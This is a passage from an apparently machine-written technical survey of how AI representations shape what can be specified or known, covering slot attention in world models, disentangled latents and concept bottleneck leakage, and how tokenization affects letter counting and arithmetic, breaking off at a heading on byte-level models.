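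If the slots had only stored the information in an awkward form, a decoder might recover it. Dey and colleagues had three of the four slot models reconstruct the dense features, then retrained the language model on these reconstructions. The reconstructions scored lower than the original features in all but one comparison. This suggests merging rather than bias, though a better decoder might recover more.

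The paper also tested how well each representation groups patches into objects, using pairs of patches from 500 photographs with at least five objects each. The task was to judge whether both patches belonged to the same object. For the slot models, the answer was yes if both patches were in the same slot. For the dense features, it was yes if a small trained classifier gave the pair a high enough similarity score. The dense features were more accurate on small objects (79.2%, against 69.8% for FT-DINO), but FT-DINO was more accurate on large ones (75.4% against 71.1%).

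The comparison favours the dense features because the classifier trained on objects that people had labelled, while the slot models had to find objects without labels. DINOSAUR, an earlier slot model, also did better than FT-DINO on small objects, reaching 74.7%, which halves the gap.

Even so, the classifier shows how the two representations differ. Suppose it gives two patches of the same wheel a similarity of 0.9, a wheel and a door of the same car 0.6, and a wheel and the road 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, the wheel is a separate object, and with a threshold of 0.5, it is part of the car. The features support both groupings, and a user can choose between them after the encoder has run. Slot attention makes that choice inside the encoder, before anyone has specified the task. If it puts the car in one slot, a later goal about the wheel depends on what that slot records about the wheel.

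But dense features don't solve the binding problem. When Dey and colleagues blacked out the parts of each picture that the question didn't mention, two popular vision-language models scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher. Irrelevant objects had evidently interfered with their answers, which slots are supposed to prevent.

### Too few slots and too many

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, varied the number of slots in a robot's vision system. They extracted between 4 and 20 slots from an encoder trained with 10 slots, and for each number they trained a separate policy to imitate expert demonstrations. They tested the policies on simulated tabletop tasks, with and without distracting objects.

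With four slots and distractors present, the robot succeeded 34% of the time. The encoder had too few slots for the robot, the target and the distractors, so features of the distractors ended up in the slots meant for the target or the gripper. With 20 slots, success with distractors rose to 60%, but success on the ordinary tasks without distractors was about 61%, down from 76% with ten slots. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the spare slots split relevant objects into parts and that the policy had trouble finding what it needed among so many vectors, but they didn't separate these two explanations. The encoder had also been trained with ten slots, so running it with 20 may have contributed to the drop.

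Despite this weakness, slots often made the robot more robust. One comparison used the same DINOv2 network with and without a slot layer on top:

| Change to the scene | Success with dense features | Success with slots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new lighting | 52% | 71% |
| Simulation, new textures | 27% | 48% |
| Simulation, added distractors | 39% | 21% |
| Real robot, new textures | 8% | 29% |
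| Real robot, added distractors | 6% | 27% |

The slots helped in every row except simulated distractors, where the encoder put unrelated objects in the same slot. Both systems did badly on the real robot, but the one with slots did better.

An earlier simulation by Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, supports the same conclusion. On a task that required lifting a red cube to a set position, a policy with slots succeeded 56% of the time, while two policies that summarised the whole image in one vector never succeeded. However, of the three encoders, only the slot encoder had trained on images from these tasks.

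### Planning with slots that bind well

These robots imitated demonstrations and did not plan. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested slots inside a world model, where the system predicts future slots and searches for actions that bring them close to those of a goal picture. Its cost function is

cost = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − gₖ‖²

where ẑₖ is the predicted value of slot k and gₖ is its value in the goal picture.

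In one task, an agent had to push a T-shaped block into position. The researchers saved the slot encoder at several stages of training and built a world model on each version. Planning success correlated strongly (0.96) with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, and levelled off once the separation was good. The best version succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a world model built on an older encoder whose slots mixed objects with the background. The older encoder caught up when the researchers added the robot's own position readings and an extra training task.

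Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the colours of the objects without retraining the models. The slot model kept the highest success rate of the three world models they compared. DINO-WM, which plans directly on dense features, came close, but the success rate of LeWM, which learned from scratch to represent the whole image as a single vector, collapsed. The slot model and DINO-WM both rely on pretrained vision networks, and the researchers think this accounts for much of their robustness. All three models failed when the shape of an object changed, since a new shape also changes how the object moves when pushed.

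This is good evidence that slots can support planning in conditions that suit them. The researchers chose K separately for each environment, with four slots for the block task and three for a task with a robot arm and a cube. Each scene contained only a few solid objects. Some tests on the block task added a distractor absent from training, but no test used a crowded scene.

Slots may also help specify goals, though Nazirjonov and colleagues didn't test this separately. DINO-WM averages its cost over patches, so if an arm covers 60 patches and a cube covers 4, matching the arm to the goal picture can count for about 15 times as much as matching the cube. In the slot model, a small object can count as much as a large one if it gets its own slot. The two models behaved similarly on the cube task, so any advantage there was probably small.

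### Liquids, crowds and institutions

The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that object-centric models assume the environment divides cleanly into separate entities. Liquids are a problem for this assumption. *SlotPi* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict videos of colliding objects, using seven object slots for one dataset. For simulated fluids, it replaced the object slots with 1,024 tokens, each describing a square of 2 by 2 pixels, "since no objects are present". With this change, the same architecture predicted the fluid more accurately than two standard methods.

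For solid objects floating on water, Li and colleagues went back to six slots. Each scene had three to five objects, which left one to three slots for the water and everything else. The model predicted well how the objects moved, including how the current turned them, so it must have captured something about the water. But nobody tested it on properties of the water itself, such as how much had spilled.

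Soft and loose materials are hard for other designs too. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that towels, bags and granular materials remain difficult for learned world models generally. *Mundo* (2026) describes a world model without slots that simulates every object as a rigid body, which restricts how it can represent cloth more than anything in slot attention does.

None of these experiments gave a system a goal about a liquid, a crowd or an institution, so what follows is inference from the equations. One such goal would be to keep water in a glass. If the water has one slot, that slot has to record how much is in the glass and how much is on the table, but a model trained on solid objects may have learned to store only one position per slot. If the water is spread over a thousand tokens, the information is there, but no single token represents the water, so whoever specifies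 the goal has to define it as a sum over tokens.

Giving each person in a crowd a slot takes a lot of computation, because many slot models compute an interaction for every pair of slots. Seven slots make 21 pairs, and 100 slots make 4,950. If 40 people share a slot instead, the weighted mean of their features may hide how harm is distributed among them. Suppose one feature measures each person's injury from 0 to 10, and everyone takes up the same area and so has equal weight. The mean is 0.25 whether one person has an injury of 10 or ten people have an injury of 1. A rule that allows bruises but forbids serious injury must treat these cases differently. A second feature that recorded the square of each injury would separate them, with means of 2.5 and 0.25. But a model trained on reconstruction would learn such a feature only if it helped reconstruct the image.

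A temperature field has a value everywhere, including inside objects. Since every patch already belongs to a slot, the natural way to represent temperature is as a property of each slot. That may be enough for the rule "don't touch anything hot", but it makes a draught crossing the room hard to express, because the draught is a pattern across many slots. Slots seem to bias the model against such patterns without ruling them out.

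Institutions such as ownership and companies don't occupy a particular region of an image. Two identical cups may belong to different people, and an encoder can't learn this from a photograph of the cups. Even with labels for who owns what, the model would probably represent a company only as a property that its employees and buildings share. Those regions couldn't be assigned entirely to a company slot unless the people and buildings lost their own slots, and an employee may also belong to a family and a union. A goal such as "don't bankrupt the company" would then have no single slot to refer to.

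Greff and colleagues meant objects to include abstract things such as categories and goals, so these problems come from slot attention on images, not from slots in general. A system could also keep the dense features alongside its slots and divide the scene again when a new goal requires it. The slot world model that Nazirjonov and colleagues tested predicts only slots, so its planner has to use the division the encoder has already made.

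## Disentangled latents and named concepts: choosing the axes of description

Slots fix how many things a model can describe, but each slot is a list of numbers, and slot attention doesn't determine what each number means. Research on disentanglement aims to make each number track one property of the world. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one in which each latent coordinate responds to changes in a single factor, such as an object's position, size or colour, and hardly responds to changes in the others. A person could then write the rule "keep coordinate 3 below 0.5" and know which property it restricts.

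### The β-VAE objective

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate and draws z from the Gaussian distributions they describe. The decoder then reconstructs the image from z. A β-VAE trains both parts to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rewards faithful reconstruction. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is the same for all images, with coordinates that are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) departs from p(z). For one coordinate, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

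A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. A coordinate with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss multiplies the total penalty by β. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE, and a higher β makes it encode less information.

Burgess and colleagues tested an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a single blob in different places. The ordinary VAE spread the blob's horizontal and vertical position over four coordinates, while the β-VAE used two.

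A heavy penalty on encoding information also makes the model discard some of it. To test which factors are lost first, one experiment gave a simplified model the true factors behind images of plain shapes and slowly raised the limit on how much information it could encode. At 3.1 nats it kept only position. By 7.3 nats it had added size, by 15.4 the kind of shape, and by 23.8 the rotation. The order depends on how much each factor affects the pixels, since drawing a shape even a few pixels out of place causes a large reconstruction error. When the limit is low, the model merges shapes that differ only in rotation, however much the rotation matters to someone.

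Later versions add more controls. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses one term to control how much information passes and another to control how it spreads over the coordinates.

### A rotation that the data cannot detect

Suppose two factors determine every image of a table. One is the cup's distance from the edge, z₁, and the other is the brightness of the room, z₂. On a suitable scale, both are independent standard Gaussians, so their joint density is

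p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and a rotation preserves area. The density of the new coordinates is therefore (1/2π) exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2), so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that rotates u back to z and then applies the old decoder produces the same images with the same probabilities. A world model's dynamics can be rewritten the same way, by rotating u back to z, predicting the next z, and rotating the result. The original and rotated models therefore fit any set of images or videos equally well.

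Suppose someone writes the rule "keep coordinate 1 fixed" to stop a robot from pushing the cup. The rule works in the first model. In the second, it fixes z₁ − z₂, so the robot may push the cup two standard deviations towards the edge if it also dims the room by two standard deviations. The rule also forbids changing the lighting alone, because raising z₂ by 1 lowers u₁ by 0.71.

The rotated model has lost no information. The cup's distance equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and a person with some labelled images could find this combination and write the rule in terms of it. The choice of axes is therefore a bias, and it does harm when people assume that each coordinate stands for one thing in the world.

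The β-VAE is partly protected against rotation because its encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. Suppose a good reconstruction needs the cup's distance to within 0.1 but the brightness only to within 0.5. The ideal noise then forms an ellipse that is narrow along distance and wide along brightness. The encoder can only produce ellipses aligned with its own axes, so a model with rotated axes must either use extra information to encode brightness or lose precision about distance. Burgess and colleagues suggest that this is why the coordinates often line up with real factors. The protection should fail when two factors affect the pixels equally, as horizontal and vertical position did in their experiment.

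### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this difficulty extends beyond Gaussians. Any set of independent continuous factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old factor while the overall distribution stays the same. One way is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretch. A method that learns from images alone has no basis for choosing between the original factors and a remix.

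The theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure in real data. That structure might still lead some methods to the right factors.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, including the β-VAE, with seven image datasets, six strengths for the extra training term and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices in a training run. They then scored how well each model's coordinates matched the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and in many cases its effect was large enough for a run with a bad setting to outscore a run with a good one.

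The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the lucky runs without labels. Settings chosen for their score on one dataset and one measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure. Models with higher scores also didn't reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task.

These figures come from 2018 methods tested on simple images, and newer methods may be more consistent. But a rule written on coordinate 3 may fail when the same program is run again, because the second run may put a different mixture of factors there.

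### What makes the axes unique

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, reduce many separate proofs of identifiability to comparing two sets of ways of remixing the concepts. Remixes in the first set leave the concepts consistent with the assumptions about their distribution. Remixes in the second set leave the mapping from concepts to observations consistent with the assumptions about that mapping. The concepts are identifiable if every remix that belongs to both sets is harmless.

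Independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, shows how this works. It assumes that the concepts are independent and that the observations are a linear function of them. Linearity rules out the stretched remixes in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Independence, with every variance set to 1, then rules out everything but rotations and reflections. If the concepts are all Gaussian, every rotation and reflection remains possible, as in the cup example. If at most one is Gaussian, only reordering and sign changes remain possible. For example, two independent concepts spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and at the corner where the first new coordinate is largest, the second must be 0. The new coordinates therefore depend on each other, so the independence assumption rules them out.

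Sparsity offers a different way to identify concepts. Squires and Ravikumar assume that at most s concepts are active in any observation, that concepts combine linearly, and that any 2s concept directions are linearly independent. They show that the concepts are then unique up to order and scale, even if there are more concepts than observed dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from trained networks, use a looser version of these assumptions that doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

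World models can also use time to rule out a rotation. Suppose the cup's distance has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one step later, and the brightness only 0.1. In the rotated model, u₁ then has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the next value of u₂, so requiring each coordinate to evolve independently would exclude the rotation. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, the cross-correlation would be zero and this requirement would not exclude the rotation.

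Interventions help for a similar reason. When the robot presses the light switch, one coordinate changes in the first model and two in the rotated one, so requiring the switch to change only one coordinate selects the first model. Squires and Ravikumar treat interventions and auxiliary labels as weak supervision, which their framework doesn't yet cover, though other researchers have proved separate results for them.

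Each remedy adds an assumption about the world:

| Remedy | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, non-Gaussian factors | The factors vary independently and combine linearly | Tall people tend to be heavier |
| Sparsity | Only a few concepts are active at once | Every scene has a temperature, a brightness and a noise level |
| Time structure | Each factor changes independently and at its own rate | A hand and the cup it holds move together |
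| Interventions | Each action changes one factor | One switch controls a lamp and a fan |
| Labels | People have labelled the factors that matter | Nobody labelled the cats |

A disentanglement method can return a definite set of coordinates even when one of its assumptions is false. For example, a method that requires independent coordinates can't use both height and weight, because the two are correlated. It might return overall size and stockiness instead. A doctor could recover a patient's weight from these two together, but a rule that used only one of them would be about size or stockiness, not weight.

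### Concepts with names

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the coordinates, so the model doesn't have to search for factors. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its current form in 2020. An encoder trained on labelled examples scores each input on every named concept, such as "hooked beak" or "red wing". A second part, the head, uses those scores to compute the final answer, such as the species of bird. A person who sees that the beak score is wrong can overwrite it, and the head will recompute the answer.

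This is the version that matters most for value specification, because a rule or reward can refer to the names. In Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues' *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), the reward for a chatbot's answer is a weighted sum of ten concept scores:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

The concepts include helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity, and their weights depend on the user's request. GPT-4o produced the labels by judging which of two answers did better on each concept. "Honesty" in this model therefore means whatever led GPT-4o to call one answer more honest than another.

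Two answers with the same ten scores earn the same reward under any weights, just as two paths did for the coffee robot that had no feature for the laptop. If the preference data also depend on an eleventh quality, the model can represent it only through its effect on the ten scores. It may have such an effect in practice, because a score can reflect qualities other than the one it is named for.

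### Leakage

Suppose the box crusher has one named concept, "taped shut", with a score between 0 and 1. Cats are equally common in taped and untaped boxes. Training rewards both accurate concept scores and good decisions about crushing, and the encoder arrives at these scores:

| | No cat | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Not taped | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Taped | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Every taped box scores above 0.5 and every untaped one below it, so the concept is 100% accurate by the usual test. But the score also lets the head determine whether there is a cat. This is leakage, in which a named coordinate carries information that its concept does not contain.

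Leakage changes what a rule on that coordinate does. Suppose tape jams the machine, so the designers add a penalty of twice the "taped" score for crushing a box. Crushing an untaped box then incurs a penalty of 0.2 without a cat and 0.8 with one, so the penalty meant for tape also depends on whether the box contains a cat. Correcting a score can also cause a mistake. Suppose an inspector sees an untaped box with a score of 0.4 and correctly changes the score to 0. The closest score the head was trained on is 0.1, which went with boxes without a cat, so the machine crushes the box and the cat in it.

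*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains the problem by distinguishing sufficient from minimal representations. A score is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Ordinary training optimizes only for sufficiency.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the leakage of a concept as

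max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the model's score, c the true concept and y the correct final answer. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything. If y is whether the box holds a cat, the tape reveals nothing about it and the score reveals everything, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure covers information that concepts carry about each other. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), which illustrates this with the concepts "red" and "edible", argues that this second kind is always undesirable.

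Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify pictures of simple 3D scenes. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final answer, so concept accuracy could not distinguish them. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell to about 33%. The second model had trained with a tenth of the weight on getting the concepts right.

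Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the task. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The biopsy concepts, such as tumour grade, don't include whether the cancer has spread, so the grade score may come to carry that information. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

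Laguna and colleagues built a reward model that uses continuous concept scores and learns concepts and preferences jointly. Both features encourage leakage. They report how accurately the model predicts the concepts, but that measure wouldn't reveal leakage. If the preference data favoured flattery, which is not among the ten concepts, the "helpfulness" score might partly reflect flattery. A developer who raised the weight on helpfulness would then get more flattery as well.

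Accuracy that is too high is one warning sign of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If a crusher is supposed to decide using only whether a box has tape, but it spares just the boxes with cats, it must be getting information from something other than the tape.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs, with one training run each. Average leakage ranged from 0.108 in a design called ProbCBM down to 0.002 in one called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so a rule written on those concepts would refer to clean variables that may not affect what the system does.

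Leakage isn't inevitable in a model that uses its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduces a design that showed no sign of leakage in two tests, whereas an older design that obtains its concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

### Strict names or accurate answers

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. For the box crusher, this turns 0.1 and 0.4 into 0, and 0.6 and 0.9 into 1. The name is now accurate, but the head again can't distinguish boxes with cats from boxes without them. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from a bird dataset and found that a head given the true values of the rest identified 84% of the birds, compared with 100% for the full set. They advise that a task is unsuited to a concept-based model if nobody can supply the missing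 concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that concept sets are usually incomplete, so a ban on leakage would make these models useless for most real tasks. With only 22 named bird concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unnamed coordinates identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well. Its training also penalised wrong answers given after all the named concepts were set to their true values, so correcting those concepts improved its answers.

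The leaky model even seemed to use the names in much the same way as the strict model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted coordinates, compared with about 4.5 for two strict models with different seeds.

People seldom check every concept, however, so Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained bird models with 50 named concepts and the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a further penalty on corrections that make the answer worse reduced that share to 51.4%.

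The harm in these tests was small. The largest increase in training loss along the way averaged 0.0054 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it, and accuracy was about 78% in both cases. But Verghese and colleagues proved that the harm has no upper limit in general, and found that it grew as the named concepts left out more of what the task needed. They suggest that a correction changes a named score but leaves the unnamed coordinates unchanged, which can give the head a combination that did not occur in training.

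Even if corrections always helped, a rule on the 22 named coordinates would leave the other 500 unconstrained. If the information about cats is among those 500, the machine can respond to cats, but nobody can write a rule about cats using only the named coordinates. Someone would first have to suspect that the information was there, find it with labelled examples, and name it.

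## Text tokens: a lossless code that still shapes what is easy to know

A language model receives text in a code that loses nothing, unlike the discrete codes that many systems use for images. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives each one an identifying number. The network then looks up a learned vector for each number. Engineers choose the list of tokens before they train the network, mainly to keep sequences short, and a typical token covers about four characters.

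But a token's ID number doesn't show how the token is spelled. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the model behind ChatGPT, which splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München" and so doesn't directly receive the letters in "München". People often explain chatbots' inability to count the r's in "strawberry" the same way.

### How byte-pair encoding splits text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. To build its list of tokens, the algorithm breaks a body of text into bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in English). It then merges the most common pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a preset size, often tens of thousands of tokens.

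Suppose the text is "hat hat hat cat cat that", and merges can't cross spaces:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 6 | h·at h·at h·at c·at c·at t·h·at |
| 2 | h + at | 4 | hat hat hat c·at c·at t·hat |
| 3 | c + at | 2 | hat hat hat cat cat t·hat |

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "chat" starts as c·h·a·t, becomes c·h·at after the first merge, and becomes c·hat after the second. The third merge doesn't apply because there is no c next to an "at", so "chat" ends up as two tokens, "c" and "hat".

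Tokenizers often have special rules for numbers. Qwen models give each digit its own token. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups from the right and produces 1|234|567. Grouping from the right gives each group a fixed place value. When grouping starts from the left, a group's place value depends on the length of the number, so the token "123" stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but for 123,000 in 123456.

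### Why letter counts survive

Decoding joins the tokens' characters in order, which gives back the original text, so two different texts can't have the same tokens. However, some tokenizers standardize unusual characters before encoding, which can lose information.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows that letter counts survive as well. Each r in a text lies inside exactly one of its tokens t₁, …, tₙ, so

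r's in the text = (r's in t₁) + (r's in t₂) + … + (r's in tₙ)

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. A network could store the count of every letter in every token and add them up. For 49,152 tokens and 26 letters, that table has about 1.3 million entries, which is small for a network with billions of parameters. Similarly, a letter's position in the word is the total length of the earlier tokens plus its place within its own token.

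The choice of tokenizer therefore introduces a bias. The tokenizer doesn't merge "strawberry" with any other word, and nothing in the encoding prevents a correct count of its letters. But the network has to learn each token's spelling from text that rarely spells words out.

Language models partly learn which letters their tokens contain. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained probes to judge from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. The probes were right 84% of the time for GPT-J, an older open model, and 75.5% of the time for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. On a small model they trained themselves, accuracy was 80% for tokens of up to three letters and 62% for those of seven or more.

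Some of this knowledge comes from the merges. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the training text with a random one, the probes still reached 58% on a BPE model, compared with 50% on a model whose tokens were whole words. The spelling of a word affects where the tokenizer cuts it. If the merge of b and c comes before the merge of c and d, a word "abcd" can become "a" and "bcd", while the opposite order can give "ab" and "cd". So tokens' letters partly determine which tokens tend to follow each other, and a network can learn that pattern.

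### Do errors follow the tokens?

If tokens cause the mistakes, a model's accuracy on a word should depend on how the tokenizer splits it. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, about strings of 4 to 10 characters and required a bare number as the answer. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but correctly located its last occurrence 32% of the time.

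For counting, accuracy fell as the true count rose (correlation −0.31) and was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (−0.05). For positions, GPT-4o, the best model, did worse when the letter was inside a longer token (about −0.25). This was the strongest pattern there for GPT-4o, but averaged over all seven models, the letter's position or the length of the word mattered more.

The errors look like ordinary counting errors, which become more common when there is more to count. But the study doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, because all the words it compared had reached the model as tokens, and short words vary little in their number of tokens. A better test would give the model the same word split into tokens in different ways.

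Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this. A tokenizer's list also includes single characters, so "cat" can be one token or three, although the model normally sees only one version during training. They gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters unusual splits of the same questions from 20 benchmarks, and measured how much of the usual performance remained:

| Model | Random finer split | Every character separate |
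|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Llama did better on some tasks when each character was its own token. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The ordinary tokens evidently made these tasks harder. But Llama still miscounted letters more than a quarter of the time with the new split, so much of the difficulty has other causes. On CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as inserting and swapping letters, the same split lowered its score by 15 points.

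One reason may be that the models don't reason letter by letter even when they could. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given single characters reconstruct whole words internally and work from those. The robustness also depends on training. Models trained only to continue text replied to separated characters with near-gibberish such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think these models treat an unusual split as a misspelling and imitate it, and that training on instructions and answers teaches them not to.

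Tokenization also affects the probability a model assigns to a string. BPE adds tokens to its vocabulary one at a time and stops at an arbitrary size, such as 32,000. Strings just inside the cutoff should resemble those just outside it, except that they take one token instead of two, so any jump in probability at the cutoff is an effect of the tokenizer. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this cutoff to measure the effect. In a model with 57 million parameters, being in the vocabulary raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 17. At 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

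Lesci and colleagues prove that a model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would show no effect, because both splits describe the same string. In practice, the effect dropped early in training and then grew again. The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff in fairly small English models, and nobody has measured the effect in the largest ones.

### Spelling a word out

A model can also split a word itself by writing out its letters before it answers. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared models on ten practical tasks that depend on characters, such as decoding ciphers and reading maps drawn in text. In a map of the puzzle game Sokoban, each character is a wall, a box or the player, and one token may cover several squares.

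DeepSeek-V3 answered 79% of the Sokoban questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length first, answered 99%. On finding rows and columns of stones in the board game Gomoku, V3 scored 53% and R1 scored 93%. R1 often listed the characters one by one, and on Gomoku it used about six times as many tokens as V3. When Hou and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score on Gomoku diagonals rose from 42% to 97%.

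Small models mostly failed, even though they contained some of the information. Hou and colleagues trained probes on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to predict how often each character occurs in a string, using the vector at the string's last token. The probes did poorly at the input, where that vector describes only the last token, but within two or three layers their score rose sharply, far above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. They predicted the counts best for ordinary words, less well for misspelt ones, and worst for random letters. Yet the same model scored 2% on a task that required typing out a text one character at a time. The model may not use the counts, even though probes can read them from its vectors.

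So the popular claim is right about the input but wrong about what models can know. Large reasoning models can now do most of these tasks, and GPT-5 scored above 90% on the majority of them, though it produced only 40% of cipher texts without an error and aligned only 36% of tables properly. Stronger models have followed since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these scores probably understate what the best current systems can do.

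### Number tokens and arithmetic

The largest effect that Zheng and colleagues found was in arithmetic. They gave Llama 3.1 sums and differences of ten-digit numbers, and grouping the digits from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no retraining. One of their sums shows why this might help:

- From the right: 8|492|079|913 + 4|877|278|482 = 13|369|358|395
- From the left: 849|207|991|3 + 487|727|848|2 = 133|693|583|95

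When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer depends only on the two groups above it and a carry. For example, 079 + 278 + 1 = 358. If the answer has an extra digit, grouping from the left shifts every boundary, so the groups no longer line up.

The tokens of the answer matter too, because a model has to produce each token in one step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks to add three-digit numbers, and varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately. These are average accuracies for the five best saved versions of each kind:

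| | Answer digit by digit | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Question digit by digit | 100% | 98.9% |
| Question as whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens drive performance, since networks with the same answer format also learned at a similar pace. The accuracies support this less clearly, because splitting only the question or only the answer into digits recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

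The format of the answer affected what probes could read from the networks much more than the format of the question did. Networks that answered digit by digit wrote the last digit first, so they could compute each digit without looking ahead. Just before the answer began, probes on these networks could read the digit due next but stayed near chance on the other two. In networks that answered with a single token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. When the digits came in their normal order, the first could depend on a carry from later ones, and probes could partly read those later digits as well.

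A probe can therefore fail to find a quantity that the question completely determines, because the network hasn't needed to compute it yet. Different number tokens also complicate comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number tokens without mentioning the difference.

Separate digits still don't give a network the size of a number directly. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, point out that a network learns the vectors for "153" and "154" separately, and each may appear too rarely for the network to learn how they differ. They put an extra token before each number, with a vector computed from the number's value, and this improved arithmetic in their tests.

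### Models that read bytes

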